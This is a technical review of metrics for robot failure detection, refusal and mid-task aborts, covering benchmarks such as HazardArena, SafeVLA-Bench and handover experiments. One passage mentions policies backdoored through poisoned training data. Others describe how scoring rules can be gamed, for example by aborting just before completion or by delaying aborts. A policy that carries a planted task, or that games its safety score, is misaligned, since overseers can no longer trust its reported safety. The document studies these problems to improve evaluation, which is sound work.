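The uncertainty method of Römer and colleagues shows how much a single TWA figure can leave out. It applies to policies that generate actions by flow matching, where a network moves random noise in small steps towards an action chunk. They fine-tune two copies of the policy on the same data in different random orders, then measure how much the copies disagree at each step about which direction to move. A single policy's actions may vary because a task has several good solutions, but if the copies disagree, the training data probably didn't determine what the policy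 should do.

Across simulated and real tasks, this method averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.72 (compared with 0.64 for the next best detector) and a TWA of 0.60. Given its false alarm rate of 19%, these figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures, at an average time of roughly 0.4. FIPER reached its TWA of 0.65 by catching many more failures, but it also raised many more false alarms. The tests used different policies and tasks, so the two TWA values don't show which detector is better.

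Running the second copy also added 89 milliseconds to each decision on the real robot. An ensemble of four copies added 251 milliseconds and raised balanced accuracy there from 0.73 to 0.78. A detection time counted in steps doesn't include this delay.

### The accuracy-timeliness frontier

TWA describes a detector at one threshold, or averaged over a few. Lowering the threshold usually makes alarms earlier but causes more false ones, so a curve describes a detector's performance better. Gu and colleagues plot balanced accuracy against average detection time as the threshold changes. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots a similar curve with F1 in place of balanced accuracy.

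F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR/(precision + TPR).

*VLA-FAIL* (2026), a paper on failure detection for fine-tuned VLA policies, reports this measure for a policy called X-VLA. In one set of tests, the paper's detector raised no false alarms and caught 52% of failures, for an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for an entropy score on the policy's actions. The ranking of detectors varied between tests. In two other sets, the *VLA-FAIL* detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 in both, while STAC had 0.42 in one and 0.99 in the other. F1 and balanced accuracy both ignore timing, so Huang, Li and colleagues plot F1 against detection time.

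The ActProbe detector computes two signals using only the commands that the policy sends to the robot. The first is how much consecutive action chunks differ over the future steps they share, as in STAC but with a single sample of each chunk. The second is the overall size of the commands in the current chunk, because large corrections often precede a failure. A small recurrent network estimates the probability of failure from these signals, the elapsed time, and an encoding of the task description. The alarm sounds when the highest estimate so far passes a fixed threshold. Since ActProbe doesn't need the policy's internal activations, it can monitor a policy whose developer keeps them private.

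One threshold setting is better than another if it gives a higher F1 without later alarms, or earlier alarms without a lower F1. The settings that no other setting beats in this way form the accuracy-timeliness frontier. Huang, Li and colleagues summarize the frontier in one number, its hypervolume, which in two dimensions is an area. A setting with an F1 of 0.8 and a detection time of 0.4 covers every combination with a lower F1 and a later alarm, a rectangle of 0.8 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.48. The hypervolume is the total area covered by all the rectangles, counting overlaps once.

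Across five combinations of policy and simulator, ActProbe's hypervolume was 12.7% larger on average than that of earlier detectors. Huang, Li and colleagues also tested the detectors using only the first quarter of each episode. On held-out tasks, ActProbe correctly ordered 73.8% of pairs of failed and successful episodes, compared with 64.8% for the running-total version of SAFE. But as in the tests of VLAConf, failures may look easier to detect than they are if failed episodes last longer than successful ones.

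The hypervolume depends heavily on how often the policy fails. A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every episode has a detection time of 0 and an F1 of 2f/(1 + f), where f is the share of episodes that fail. This useless detector has a hypervolume of 0.18 if 10% of episodes fail, 0.67 if half fail, and 0.95 if 90% fail. In the 20-episode example, it would beat detector A, whose single setting covers an area of 0.38. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only when measured on the same episodes, and even then a designer needs to know which part of the frontier produced the advantage. Huang, Li and colleagues vary the permitted false alarm rate from 2% to 95%, but few users would accept a robot that stops in most of its successful episodes. AURC has a similar problem, because it averages over coverages that nobody would choose.

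Whether detector B beats detector A also depends on how the detection time treats missed failures. B's area is 0.56 if the detection time excludes them and 0.28 if it counts them as 1.

ActProbe's advantage in simulation did not make it reliable on a real robot. Huang, Li and colleagues trained it in simulation and applied it, without further training, to a humanoid robot picking up a pear and a milk carton. They counted a trial as correct if ActProbe raised an alarm in a failure or raised none in a success. It was correct in 6 of 12 trials with the pear and 5 of 12 with the carton, compared with 2 and 3 for the running-total version of SAFE. But the better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, is correct in at least 6 of any 12 trials, so ActProbe did no better than that rule with the pear and worse with the carton.

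### Episode length as a clock

All of these timing measures divide the alarm time by the maximum episode length, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose that maximum rises from 300 steps to 600 in the example of detectors A and B, and every alarm still sounds at the same step. A's detection time falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and B's from 0.1 to 0.05. A's TWA rises to 0.80 and B's to only 0.69, so A now ranks above B, even though neither the detectors nor the robot's movements before the alarms have changed.

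A detection time that is a small fraction of the maximum episode length can be a large fraction of an actual episode. In the chair-pushing test, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports an average detection time of 0.27 for FIPER. The limit was 22 decisions, so 0.27 is about six decisions, and the average episode lasted only eight.

Alarm timing also depends on how often the detector can respond. A monitor that checks only when the policy computes a new action chunk can't raise an alarm between those checks. If the policy carries out 25 steps per chunk and an episode lasts at most 140 steps, a gripper that starts to slip just after a check can go undetected for almost 18% of the maximum episode length. When a failure develops within a second, that delay may matter more than the choice of detector.

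For a hazardous task, the useful measure is the time from the alarm to the commit point, the last moment when harm can be prevented. This time, in seconds or steps, should be compared with the time the fallback needs. When timing is scored as a fraction of the episode, two alarms at 0.4 are equally good even if one leaves three seconds to set the bottle down and the other comes after it has hit the floor. The hand-marked failure times of Gu and colleagues are closer to what is needed, but they mark when a person noticed trouble, which may be well before or after the commit point.

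### Task failure and harm

These detectors learn from labels of task success and failure, which don't measure harm. In the T-pushing test, an episode fails if the object overlaps its target by less than 90% when time runs out, even if nothing breaks. Missing such a failure lowers TPR as much as missing a dropped bottle.

A robot can also cause harm and still complete its task. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the rack but places the bottle correctly, the episode is labeled a "success". An alarm when the glass falls would count as a false alarm and lower the TNR. A detector that raises no alarm for such accidents could therefore have a higher TWA but be worse at preventing harm.

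The labels are most misleading when the task itself is prohibited. If nobody should put the bottle on the cracked shelf, an episode that ends with the bottle there is harmful, but its ordinary task label would be "success". SAFE would learn to give such an episode a low failure score. FIPER would treat its observations as familiar, and the calibration would set the threshold high enough that a smooth placement rarely set off an alarm. To score such a detector properly, researchers would have to label the harmful event in each episode and the last moment when stopping could have prevented it.

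## From what moment is a stop too late to count as declining the task?

A robot that never moves has declined the task, and a robot that stops after setting the wine bottle on the cracked shelf has not. For stops in between, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off. There are four obvious candidates:

- Before any motion: the arm stays where it started.
- Before engaging the object: the gripper never comes near the bottle.
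- Before the commit point: the robot stops while it can still prevent the harm.
- Before completion: the bottle never ends up on the shelf.

In the earlier 200-step example, a monitor stopped the robot at step 150, while it was carrying the bottle. Suppose the gripper came near the bottle at step 40 and the commit point was at step 180. The stop then counts as declining only under the last two cut-offs. A stop at step 190, as the gripper opens, would count only under the last cut-off.

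### Before any motion

A "no motion" rule needs a tolerance because even an arm under a hold command shifts slightly. Jang and colleagues set theirs at 5 cm. In their tests, an arm holding its position moved a few millimeters at most over 300 steps, while reaching an object requires moving tens of centimeters. They sort every episode into one of four categories: completion of some task, contact without completion, motion of at least 5 cm without contact, and non-start.

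The third category is necessary because a robot can move a long way without touching anything. When SmolVLA received the instruction "do something", it made no contact in 153 of 200 episodes. In all 153, the arm moved at least 5 cm, and the median maximum displacement was 42 cm.

The tolerance matters most for a policy that has learned to hold still imperfectly. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a GR00T policy three times with different random seeds. In 15% of the training examples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made holding still the correct response. They ran the three policies for 1,800 episodes on such inputs. No episode ended in a completed task and almost none involved contact, but the policies still issued small movements that added up. Depending on the input, the share of non-starts was 87.5% to 100% for one policy, 25%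 to 81% for another and 1% to 57% for the third.

That third policy's median drift was between 4.8 and 8.1 cm, so with a 10 cm tolerance, most of its contact-free episodes would have counted as non-starts. A non-start rate should therefore be reported with the distances the arm moved. Jang and colleagues defend the stricter rule on the grounds that people near a robot with no task have reason to expect it to stay still.

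They also compared simpler ways to prevent unwanted starts. The gate that compares two action chunks on the first image held the arm still on at least 96% of meaningless inputs for five of the six policies, and it wrongly blocked at most 5% of their ordinary instructions. The written warning not to move without a task made three policies complete more unrequested tasks. Blocking all motion when the instruction is empty would solve only that case, since π0.5 completed an unrequested task in 180 of 200 episodes after "do something" and 173 of 200 after "xxx". When the instruction named a missing object, all three fine-tuned policies still started moving every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

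These experiments included no hazardous tasks. A robot with no valid task has no reason to move, so "before any motion" is the right cut-off. But a robot asked to put a bottle on a cracked shelf may have to approach the shelf to see the crack. Under a no-motion rule, a robot that finds the crack and withdraws would count the same as one that puts the bottle down.

### Attempt, commit and success

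Chen and colleagues designed HazardArena to measure how far a robot gets with a hazardous task. Its 51 simulated tasks cover seven kinds of hazard: electrical, fire, chemical, food, property, privacy and personal injury. Each hazardous task has matched safe versions that need similar movements in a similar scene. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in a safe version and on a stovetop in the hazardous one. If a policy can do the safe version but not the hazardous one, lack of motor skill is a less likely explanation.

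The simulator records the first time that each of three events occurs:

- Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, usually the one it has to move. This distance is the same for all tasks and policies.
- Commit: the gripper or the object it should be moving enters a critical region defined for that task, such as the space above a pet's bowl or a shell around a power socket.
- Success: the simulator's test for a completed task is met. In a hazardous task, this means that the harmful act is complete.

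For an object o and a critical region R, the commit test is

d(o, R) ≤ ε,

where d is the shortest distance between them and ε is a tolerance chosen for the task. The simulator looks for a commit only after an attempt, and for success only after a commit, so an arm that happens to pass over the stove doesn't set off the later events. A commit doesn't require a successful grasp. If the robot drops a fork and then moves its empty gripper to the socket, it has still committed.

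Because the events are ordered, the differences between their rates divide the episodes into four groups. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLA policies on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks and then tested them on the hazardous versions, with up to 150 episodes per task. The results for inserting an object into a power outlet were:

| Policy | Never came near (1 − attempt) | Approached only (attempt − commit) | Committed but did not finish (commit − success) | Finished (success) |
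|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 43% | 38% | 8% | 11% |
| VLA-Adapter | 32% | 22% | 10% | 36% |
| NORA | 15% | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| π0 | 7% | 13% | 36% | 44% |

NORA has a higher commit rate than VLA-Adapter (0.62 against 0.46) but a slightly lower completion rate (0.34 against 0.36), so it reached the socket more often and then failed there more often. Judged by completion alone, it would look marginally safer. With at most 150 episodes per policy, the difference in completion could easily be chance, while the difference in commits is less likely to be.

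The first two groups are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues associate episodes that have no attempt with holding still, and episodes that have an attempt but no commit with approaching and then withdrawing. A clumsy policy produces the same pattern. On the safe version of the outlet task, where there was nothing to decline, OpenVLA-OFT approached without committing in 54% of episodes, compared with 38% on the hazardous version.

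A better test is whether a policy that has approached the object is less likely to commit when the task is hazardous. On the outlet task, neither π0 nor VLA-Adapter showed this sign of withdrawing. π0 committed after 84% of its attempts in the safe version and 86% in the hazardous one, and VLA-Adapter committed after 68% in both.

Even a lower commit rate in the hazardous version of a task doesn't prove caution. In a task of putting an egg in a microwave, π0's commit rate fell from 35% in the safe version to 11% in the hazardous one. The policy had been trained on the safe version but had never received the hazardous instruction, so unfamiliarity could explain the drop.

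Chen and colleagues also exclude episodes that time out or fail to initialize. Their rates include many unfinished episodes, so "time out" probably refers to a technical fault, not to reaching the step limit. A benchmark for refusals should define the term, because a robot that correctly holds still will also run until the step limit.

### Refusals that begin with an approach

HazardArena can also generate demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot performs a harmless first part of the task, approaches the relevant part of the workspace, and returns to its home pose before entering the critical region. A policy that copied these demonstrations perfectly would move every time but never commit. A no-motion rule would mark all of its refusals as failures, and a rule based on the attempt event would do so whenever the gripper came within 10 cm of the object.

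Chen and colleagues mixed equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations and retrained two of the policies. Averaged across tasks, the rates were:

| Policy and training | Safe tasks finished | Hazardous tasks finished | Hazardous tasks with a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe demonstrations only | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| π0, safe demonstrations only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
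| π0, with refusals | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The policies finished as many safe tasks as before, so the drop in commits isn't due to a general loss of skill. The remaining failures were concentrated in tasks whose safe and hazardous versions are hard to tell apart, such as handing an object to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies may have learned surface features of the hazardous tasks. They don't report attempt rates after retraining, so the results don't show how often the robot held still and how often it approached and turned back.

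A repeat of the comparison used π0 on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories. In the five hazardous tasks, a soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the cigarette was unlit and the power strip was disconnected. With safe demonstrations only, the robot finished the hazardous task in 198 of 500 trials (39.6%), including 82 of the 100 trials with the mannequin. With refusals added, it finished in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The average completion rate on the safe tasks was 46.0% before refusals were added and 47.4% after.

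The researchers also checked the videos for trials in which the arm began the hazardous movement and then stalled, which they call "intent". They treat intent as the real-world counterpart of a commit, but beginning a movement is a looser condition than entering a critical region. They warn that a low completion rate is evidence of refusal only if intent and engagement are also low, but they publish neither rate. The trials are therefore strong evidence that training prevented completion, but weaker evidence about how early the robot stopped.

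### Why completion is too late

If failing to complete a task counted as declining it, π0 would get credit for declining in 67% of hazardous episodes before any refusal training. In 28% of all episodes, it reached the critical region and then failed to finish.

Hou and colleagues measured a similar problem, Failed Persistence, in episodes with false-premise instructions. In the failed episodes, the gripper approached the original object an average of 59% to 74% as far as in the matching valid episode, depending on the policy. The average size of the arm's commands fell by only 13% to 37%. The episodes varied widely, so the policies may have really disengaged in some.

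Requiring a recorded stop before completion would remove the clumsy failures from the count, but it would still accept stops that come too late to help. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can spot household robots' unsafe actions in 438 simulated or generated videos. One of its measures counts a warning as effective if it comes between the first visible sign of danger and the impact. For GPT-5.1, 144 of 329 warnings met this condition, but 40 of those 144 came after the point of no return, according to the paper's breakdown by phase.

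### How well does the commit point work as a cut-off?

The commit point is a better cut-off because it separates stops that can prevent the harm from stops that can't. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, applies the same principle by giving no credit for prevention to an intervention that comes after the last preventable action. But those agents propose one action at a time, and the monitor can block each one before it takes effect. A robot arm moves continuously, so someone has to decide at what point along its path a stop can no longer prevent the harm.

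HazardArena defines a critical region by hand for each of its ten tasks, and a robot that stops inside the region has already committed to the task. If the region for the bottle task began 10 cm above the shelf, a robot that stopped with the bottle at 8 cm would have committed, but if it began at 5 cm, the same stop would count as declining. Chen and colleagues argue that task-specific regions are acceptable because they are observable and serve only for diagnosis, not as training rewards. Observable regions make the measurement repeatable, but they don't show that the boundaries are in the right place. A study could test the placement by moving each boundary a few centimeters and reporting how many stops change category.

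A robot can also enter the region while the harm is still preventable. A robot holding a phone just above a hot stove can still take it away, yet HazardArena counts the episode as a commit. It also counts the empty gripper at the socket, although the gripper is no longer holding the fork. The commit event is therefore a good measure of how far the robot pursued the hazardous task, but it can classify a stop as too late even when the stop prevented the harm. To judge whether a stop came in time, an evaluator needs a separate marker for the last moment when the harm could be prevented.

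Pu and colleagues had two annotators watch each video, label it, and mark the moment from which a stop is too late to count as declining the task. Agreement was strong overall by standard statistical measures, but 238 of the 438 videos (54%) needed a second round because the annotators had chosen different categories or their timings differed by more than a set tolerance. Another annotator could easily label a stop close to that moment differently.

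The last useful moment for an alarm comes earlier than the commit point, and how much earlier depends on the system:

latest useful observation = commit time − monitor's delay − time needed to stop.

Pu and colleagues set their intervention deadline 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. Their monitor, which combines a fast model with a slower one, had an average delay of 3.10 seconds. In HazardArena, the vision-language model that judged the scene took about 3.04 seconds per query. If a robot reaches the point of no return 9 seconds into an episode and needs half a second to stop, a monitor with a 3-second delay must receive an image showing the hazard by 5.5 seconds. If a crack first becomes visible at 7 seconds, this monitor would respond too late, though a faster one could still prevent the harm.

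A single commit point is hardest to define for gradual harms. When a robot pours water on a laptop, HazardArena places the commit point where the cup enters the space above the laptop, which may be before any water has left the cup. Any later stop counts as late, whether the cup has spilled a few drops or is empty, although the damage may be very different. A commit point is even harder to define for pressing on a glass, because the force rises while the gripper barely moves, and no region of space separates a safe press from one that cracks the glass.

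For such tasks, the commit point could be the moment when harm begins or a measured quantity reaches a preset limit, such as when the first drop leaves the cup or the force exceeds 10 newtons. The evaluator would then record how much water fell or how high the force rose. Some harms need no contact, such as recording confidential documents with a camera. HazardArena's inventory includes tasks of this kind, but it lists no critical regions for them. A natural commit point would be just before the camera captures the first legible image.

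A task can also have several irreversible moments. HazardArena partly allows for this by giving each stage of a long task its own attempt and commit. The evaluator still has to decide which commit matters for the label. In a task that mixes two cleaning products, for example, pouring the first into an empty bucket may be harmless, while adding the second releases harmful gas. If several stages are harmful, the label should depend on the commit of the first harmful stage, because a later stop can't prevent all of the harm.

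### Labeling a stop

A recorded abstention should count as declining the task only if the robot stops before the commit point, and reports should distinguish stops made before the robot moves from later ones. An episode with no recorded abstention is either a completed task or a failed attempt, however little the robot achieved.

| Label | Condition | What the label supports |
|---|---|---|
| Before motion | The arm stays within a stated tolerance of its starting position and touches nothing | The robot declined the instruction and left the scene unchanged |
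| Before commit | The robot moves but never reaches the commit point, even during its fallback | The robot gave up the task in time to prevent the hazard |
| After commit | The robot reaches the commit point before or after it decides to stop | The system responded, but too late to count as declining |

The label depends on what the robot physically does, so an alarm before the commit point isn't enough if the arm continues past that point. The evaluator also has to keep watching after the stop, because a robot that drifts or drops the bottle may still cause the hazard.

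Many policies can't report a decision. For these, the evaluator should define in advance which behavior counts as an abstention, such as returning to the home pose and staying there until the episode ends. The matched safe task is then essential because it shows whether the robot also does this when it should carry out the task.

A stop before motion is the closest equivalent to a classifier's rejection, but a policy that declines at the start may still finish the task if it takes over midway, as Liu and colleagues found. A stop before commit shows that the robot avoided the specified hazard, but not that it recognized the danger at the outset or that the stop itself was harmless. The robot may have knocked over a glass on the way, so other incidents need to be counted separately. A stop after commit may limit the damage or add to it, and the label alone doesn't show which happened.

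Some episodes have no commit point that an evaluator can verify. *StepSafe* includes such cases when it measures whether a monitor identified the danger, but excludes them when it measures timing. The same approach suits robots, provided evaluators report how many episodes they excluded from the timing measure.

Suppose a robot receives a hazardous instruction 100 times. It stops before moving in 20 episodes, after moving but before the commit point in 45, and after the commit point in 10. In the other 25 it never stops, and it completes the task in 15 and fails in 10. The share of episodes counted as declined is 20% if the robot must not move at all, 65% if it must stop before the commit point, 75% if any stop before completion counts, and 85% if every unfinished task counts. If the same robot stops before the commit point in 40 of 100 matched safe tasks, much of the 65% may come from a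 general tendency to stop.

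## How should a late abort be scored?

The label "after commit" doesn't show how much harm the robot did or prevented. One robot may stop pouring after a few drops have reached the laptop, while another may stop so abruptly that it throws the rest of the cup across the desk. A scoring rule should distinguish these cases and should not make carrying on look better than stopping.

### Stops that cause harm

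*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) cites a test in which a Franka arm carried water. A controller that ignored the liquid stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that modeled the liquid's motion took 0.87 seconds, and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. To finish at the same time, the gentler stop must begin 0.14 seconds earlier, so the right moment for an alarm depends on what the robot is carrying.

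Stopping can cause different problems for other robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that cutting the power may release a load and that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall.

Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe noncompletion" for an unfinished task that ends in a stable state without harm. A robot that aborts while holding a full container still has to steady it or set it down. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot manipulation, keeps the simulation running for five seconds after a success because the object may not yet be stable. Aborted tasks need a similar observation period.

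### Taking over in the middle of a task

Liu and colleagues measure the harm from stopping in more detail with handover experiments. An ordinary policy, OpenVLA-OFT, began each prohibited task. The early takeover came ten steps after the first command to close the gripper, and the later one came halfway between that point and completion. Every policy took over from the same restored states, so the outcomes can be compared directly.

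The researchers used 11 simulated tasks and recorded three results separately:

- Prohibited completion: the robot completes the task it should have given up.
- Physical incident: the held object drops, or another object falls.
- Saturated commands: in at least 5% of steps, an arm command reaches the limit that the controller accepts.

They count a held object as dropped if it is more than 10 cm below its height at takeover and touches neither the gripper nor the goal for two steps in a row.

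Their own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), produced the bottle-holding policy described earlier. It starts from demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaces each action chunk with commands that keep the arm still and the gripper in its current state. The policy learns these replacements while continuing to imitate the original demonstrations of other tasks. Two of the alternatives, GradDiff and NPO-RT, push the policy away from the prohibited demonstrations without teaching it what to do instead. A third trains the policy to return the robot to its home pose.

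| Policy after takeover | Prohibited completion | Physical incidents | Saturated commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| GradDiff | 11.7% | 27.5% | 99.4% |
| NPO-RT | 31.9% | 19.9% | 46.9% |
| Return to home pose | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

GradDiff and the home-returning policy completed the prohibited task almost equally often, but GradDiff caused nearly seven times as many incidents. NPO-RT completed about 1.5% of prohibited tasks when it started them itself, compared with 31.9% after a takeover.

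Non-completion and safety differed even more clearly in a second setting, where poisoned training data had taught the policy to move a particular box to a particular place. Six of the seven modified policies never completed this planted task, but their incident rates ranged from 0% to 40%.

SAFI's results depend on teaching the policy to hold still throughout the task. When the researchers used only examples from before the gripper closed, the policy still declined the task from the start, but after a takeover it completed 100% of the bowl-placing tasks and 98.7% of the basket tasks. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole demonstration reduced completion to 0.6% in both groups. On permitted tasks, SAFI lowered the success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points in any of the three groups, compared with the original policy.

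The incident counts may be too high because the rule for drops can count an ordinary release as a drop. If a robot lowered a bottle 15 cm to the table and gently let go, the rule would record a drop, since the table is neither the gripper nor the goal. The original policy's 12.1% probably includes ordinary releases too, because on tasks that involve putting an item in a basket, all of its incidents occurred in successful episodes that ended with the item touching the basket.

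Another reason SAFI had zero incidents is that Liu and colleagues used only tasks on which a scripted hold had proved harmless. They ran all the experiments in simulation, with one type of policy and one training seed. They also chose the takeover moments and told each policy during training which task was prohibited. The results therefore show how a robot can behave once it has decided to stop, but not whether it would recognize a hazard in time.

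### Locating the harm in a recording

An incident flag doesn't show how far the robot exceeded a safe limit, or whether it did so before or after the stop. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measure this kind of detail by computing a trace for each safety condition at every step of a simulated episode. They use eight types of conditions. These include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 mm on the displacement of bystander objects, and 15 degrees on the tilt of an object in transit. For an upper limit, the trace is

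robustness at step t = limit − measured value at step t.

A positive robustness value means the robot is within the limit. The first negative value marks when the violation began, and the lowest value shows how bad it became. If the force limit is 200 newtons and the arm hits a shelf with 300 newtons at step 100, the robustness of the force condition at that step is −100 newtons.

To compare newtons with millimeters and degrees, the researchers choose a "severe" value for each condition, usually twice the limit. The depth of a violation is then

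depth = min(1, excess over the limit/(severe value − limit)).

With a severe value of 400 newtons, impacts of 201, 300 and 500 newtons have depths of 0.005, 0.5 and 1, respectively. The Violation Severity Index of an episode is its greatest depth across all conditions. Any collision of the arm with itself has a depth of 1.

On a set of tabletop tasks, all 15 policies with success rates above 90% violated at least one condition in 18% to 28% of their episodes. In a simulated kitchen, π0 had unsafe successes in 12.3% of episodes and π0.5 in 19.8%, but π0 had the higher severity index, at 0.318 compared with 0.195. This is partly because π0 violated a condition more often in failed episodes, and partly because its violations were more severe. Dividing each index by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average severity per unsafe episode of about 0.57 for π0 and 0.40 for π0.5.

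Fan and colleagues did not score aborts, but the same traces could show what happened before and after a stop. Suppose the arm hits the shelf with 300 newtons at step 100, begins to stop at step 150, and tilts a full cup by 21 degrees during its fallback. The depth is 0.5 before the stop and 0.4 after it. The index for the whole episode is 0.5, the same as if the fallback had caused no violation. An evaluator should therefore report the two depths separately.

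Some violations begin before the robot stops and continue afterwards. On the tabletop tasks, the longest violation of the force limit in an unsafe episode typically lasted one step, while a displaced object typically stayed out of place for 42 steps. If the arm pushes a glass 8 mm before stopping, the glass will still be 8 mm out of place afterwards. The evaluator should count this violation once, at the step where it began, and add only further movement after the stop.

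The list of conditions may also have to change when the robot aborts. Putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so Fan and colleagues turn off the tilt condition for the whole task. The condition would stay off after an abort, even though the robot no longer needs to tilt the bottle. A prohibited task needs its own condition, because a robot can place the bottle smoothly on a cracked shelf without violating any of the eight conditions.

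These traces also leave out some kinds of harm. The tilt condition measures the angle of the cup, so it would miss water that sloshes out of a level cup during a hard stop. The simulator computes contact forces only once per step, which makes the measured peak force of a brief impact unreliable.

### Three ways to count the same aborts

In a hypothetical test, two policies receive the same 100 episodes, 20 of them hazardous. P1 decides before moving whether to attempt the task, while P2 starts every task and sometimes aborts midway.

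| Outcome | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous task completed | 8 | 4 |
| Hazardous task declined before motion | 12 | 0 |
| Hazardous task aborted before the commit point | 0 | 6 |
| Hazardous task aborted after the commit point, no incident | 0 | 6 |
| Hazardous task aborted after the commit point, with an incident | 0 | 4 |
| Permitted task declined or aborted | 8 | 4 |
| Permitted task completed | 72 | 76 |

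This example assigns a loss of 1 to each completed hazard and 0 to each completed permitted task. P1 has no late aborts, so however they are scored, its coverage is 80%, its selective risk is 8/80, or 0.10, and its joint risk is 0.08. P2's results depend on how the evaluator counts its ten late aborts.

| Convention for late aborts | P2's coverage | P2's selective risk | P2's joint risk | Lower selective risk |
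|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are abstentions, like any other abort | 80% | 4/80 = 0.05 | 0.04 | P2 |
| They are covered failures | 90% | 14/90 = 0.156 | 0.14 | P1 |
| They are covered, but only incidents are losses | 90% | 8/90 = 0.089 | 0.08 | P2 |

Each policy behaves the same way in all three rows, but P2's selective risk ranges from half of P1's to more than one and a half times P1's. Under the third convention, P2 has the lower selective risk even though both policies have eight losses in 100 episodes. Its six harmless late aborts count as covered, so they increase the denominator without adding losses.

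These conventions all treat an episode with an early abort as an abstention, so none of them counts harm from the abort, such as a bottle dropped on the way back to the home pose.

### What each convention rewards

If every abort counts as an abstention, a policy can remove an error from its selective risk by stopping just before the episode ends. P2 could reduce its selective risk to zero by aborting its four completed hazards just before they finished, even if it had already done most of the damage.

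*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem with vehicles that check hazard warnings from other vehicles. An error rate that counts only firm decisions favors any rule that abstains, so the paper recommends reading that rate together with the share of undecided cases. A vehicle that stays undecided and takes no action can still run into the hazard.

The second convention removes this incentive by treating a late abort as a failure. It has a precedent in *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where language models monitor 1,139 recorded tasks in which a software agent moves towards irreversible harm, such as deleting important files. An interruption at or after the point where continuing would cause that harm receives no credit. This rule suits a test of foresight, and it made little difference to the results because late interruptions were rare. GPT-4o,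 the best model, interrupted too early in 31.1% of cases and too late in only 0.7%.

Under this convention, however, a robot that has passed the commit point cannot reduce its loss by stopping. If P2 completed the ten hazardous tasks that it now aborts late, its selective risk would still be 0.156. Continuing even has an advantage when the robot is unsure whether the task is hazardous. If a monitor estimates a 70% chance of hazard after the commit point, the expected loss is 0.7 whether the robot stops or continues. Because continuing also leaves a 30% chance of completing a permitted task, a policy trained on this score would learn to finish.

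The third convention rewards avoiding incidents, but it can also reward delay. If P2 delayed its six early aborts until after the commit point without causing any incidents, its coverage would rise to 96%. Its selective risk would fall from 0.089 to 0.083, even though the robot would have come closer to causing harm in six episodes. Joint risk would not change, so it is the safer number to compare under this convention.

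Leaving the decision to stop out of the score doesn't solve the problem either. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examines a benchmark in which language models complete requests by calling software tools. The official scorer skips turns that lack information the model needs. One model, gemma-4-E4B-it, had tried to act on the incomplete request in 45.1% of the items with such turns that it passed. Models that held back lost nothing on the skipped turn but could fail later. Of the items they failed, 18% failed because the model replied on a later turn without calling a tool. A robot benchmark that scores only completed tasks creates a similar imbalance, since a robot that guesses correctly gets full credit and one that stops to check may run out of time.

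### A graded loss

A graded loss measures the harm in each episode without first having to classify the abort as an abstention or a failure:

loss = harm before the stop + additional harm caused by the stop and the fallback.

If the robot never stops, the loss is the harm over the whole episode. Averaging this loss over all episodes gives a graded form of joint risk. The second term also applies to early aborts, so a bottle that falls during the carry now counts.

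To apply this to the example, set the loss from a completed hazard at 1. Let v be the average loss from a late abort with an incident, and w the average loss from a late abort without one. If P2's early aborts are harmless, its average loss is

(4 + 4v + 6w)/100.

The joint risks under the three conventions are special cases of this formula. Counting late aborts as abstentions sets v and w to 0, counting them as failures sets both to 1, and counting only incidents sets v to 1 and w to 0.

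| Loss with an incident (v) | Loss without one (w) | P2's average loss | P1's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.08 |

An incident can also be worse than the hazard the robot was trying to prevent. If the robot drops a heavy bottle on someone's foot instead of placing it on a cracked shelf, v should be greater than 1.

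A robot that never moves would have a graded loss of zero, so evaluators need to report graded loss alongside the share of permitted tasks completed. In the example, P1 completes 72 of the 80 permitted tasks (90%) and P2 completes 76 (95%). P2 may therefore be preferable even if its average loss is slightly higher, depending on how much the user values the completed chores.

### Who chooses the weights?

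The graded loss requires someone to decide how a dropped bottle compares with a broken shelf, and reasonable people may disagree. For example, one severe value in *SafeVLA-Bench*, 400 newtons, uses a factor of two taken from a technical specification on contact between people and robots, although no people appear in the simulations. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that equal depths don't represent equal harm.

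The choice of limits also affects the results. When the researchers reduced the force limit from 200 to 100 newtons, the average share of unsafe episodes on the tabletop tasks rose from 22% to 39%. The ranking of the policies was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the new and original rankings across six moderate changes to the limits, where 1 means the same order. But some of these changes had no effect because the robots never came near the limit. Among the comparisons in which at least one value changed, the average correlation was 0.75, and the best policy stayed the same in 39 of 57.

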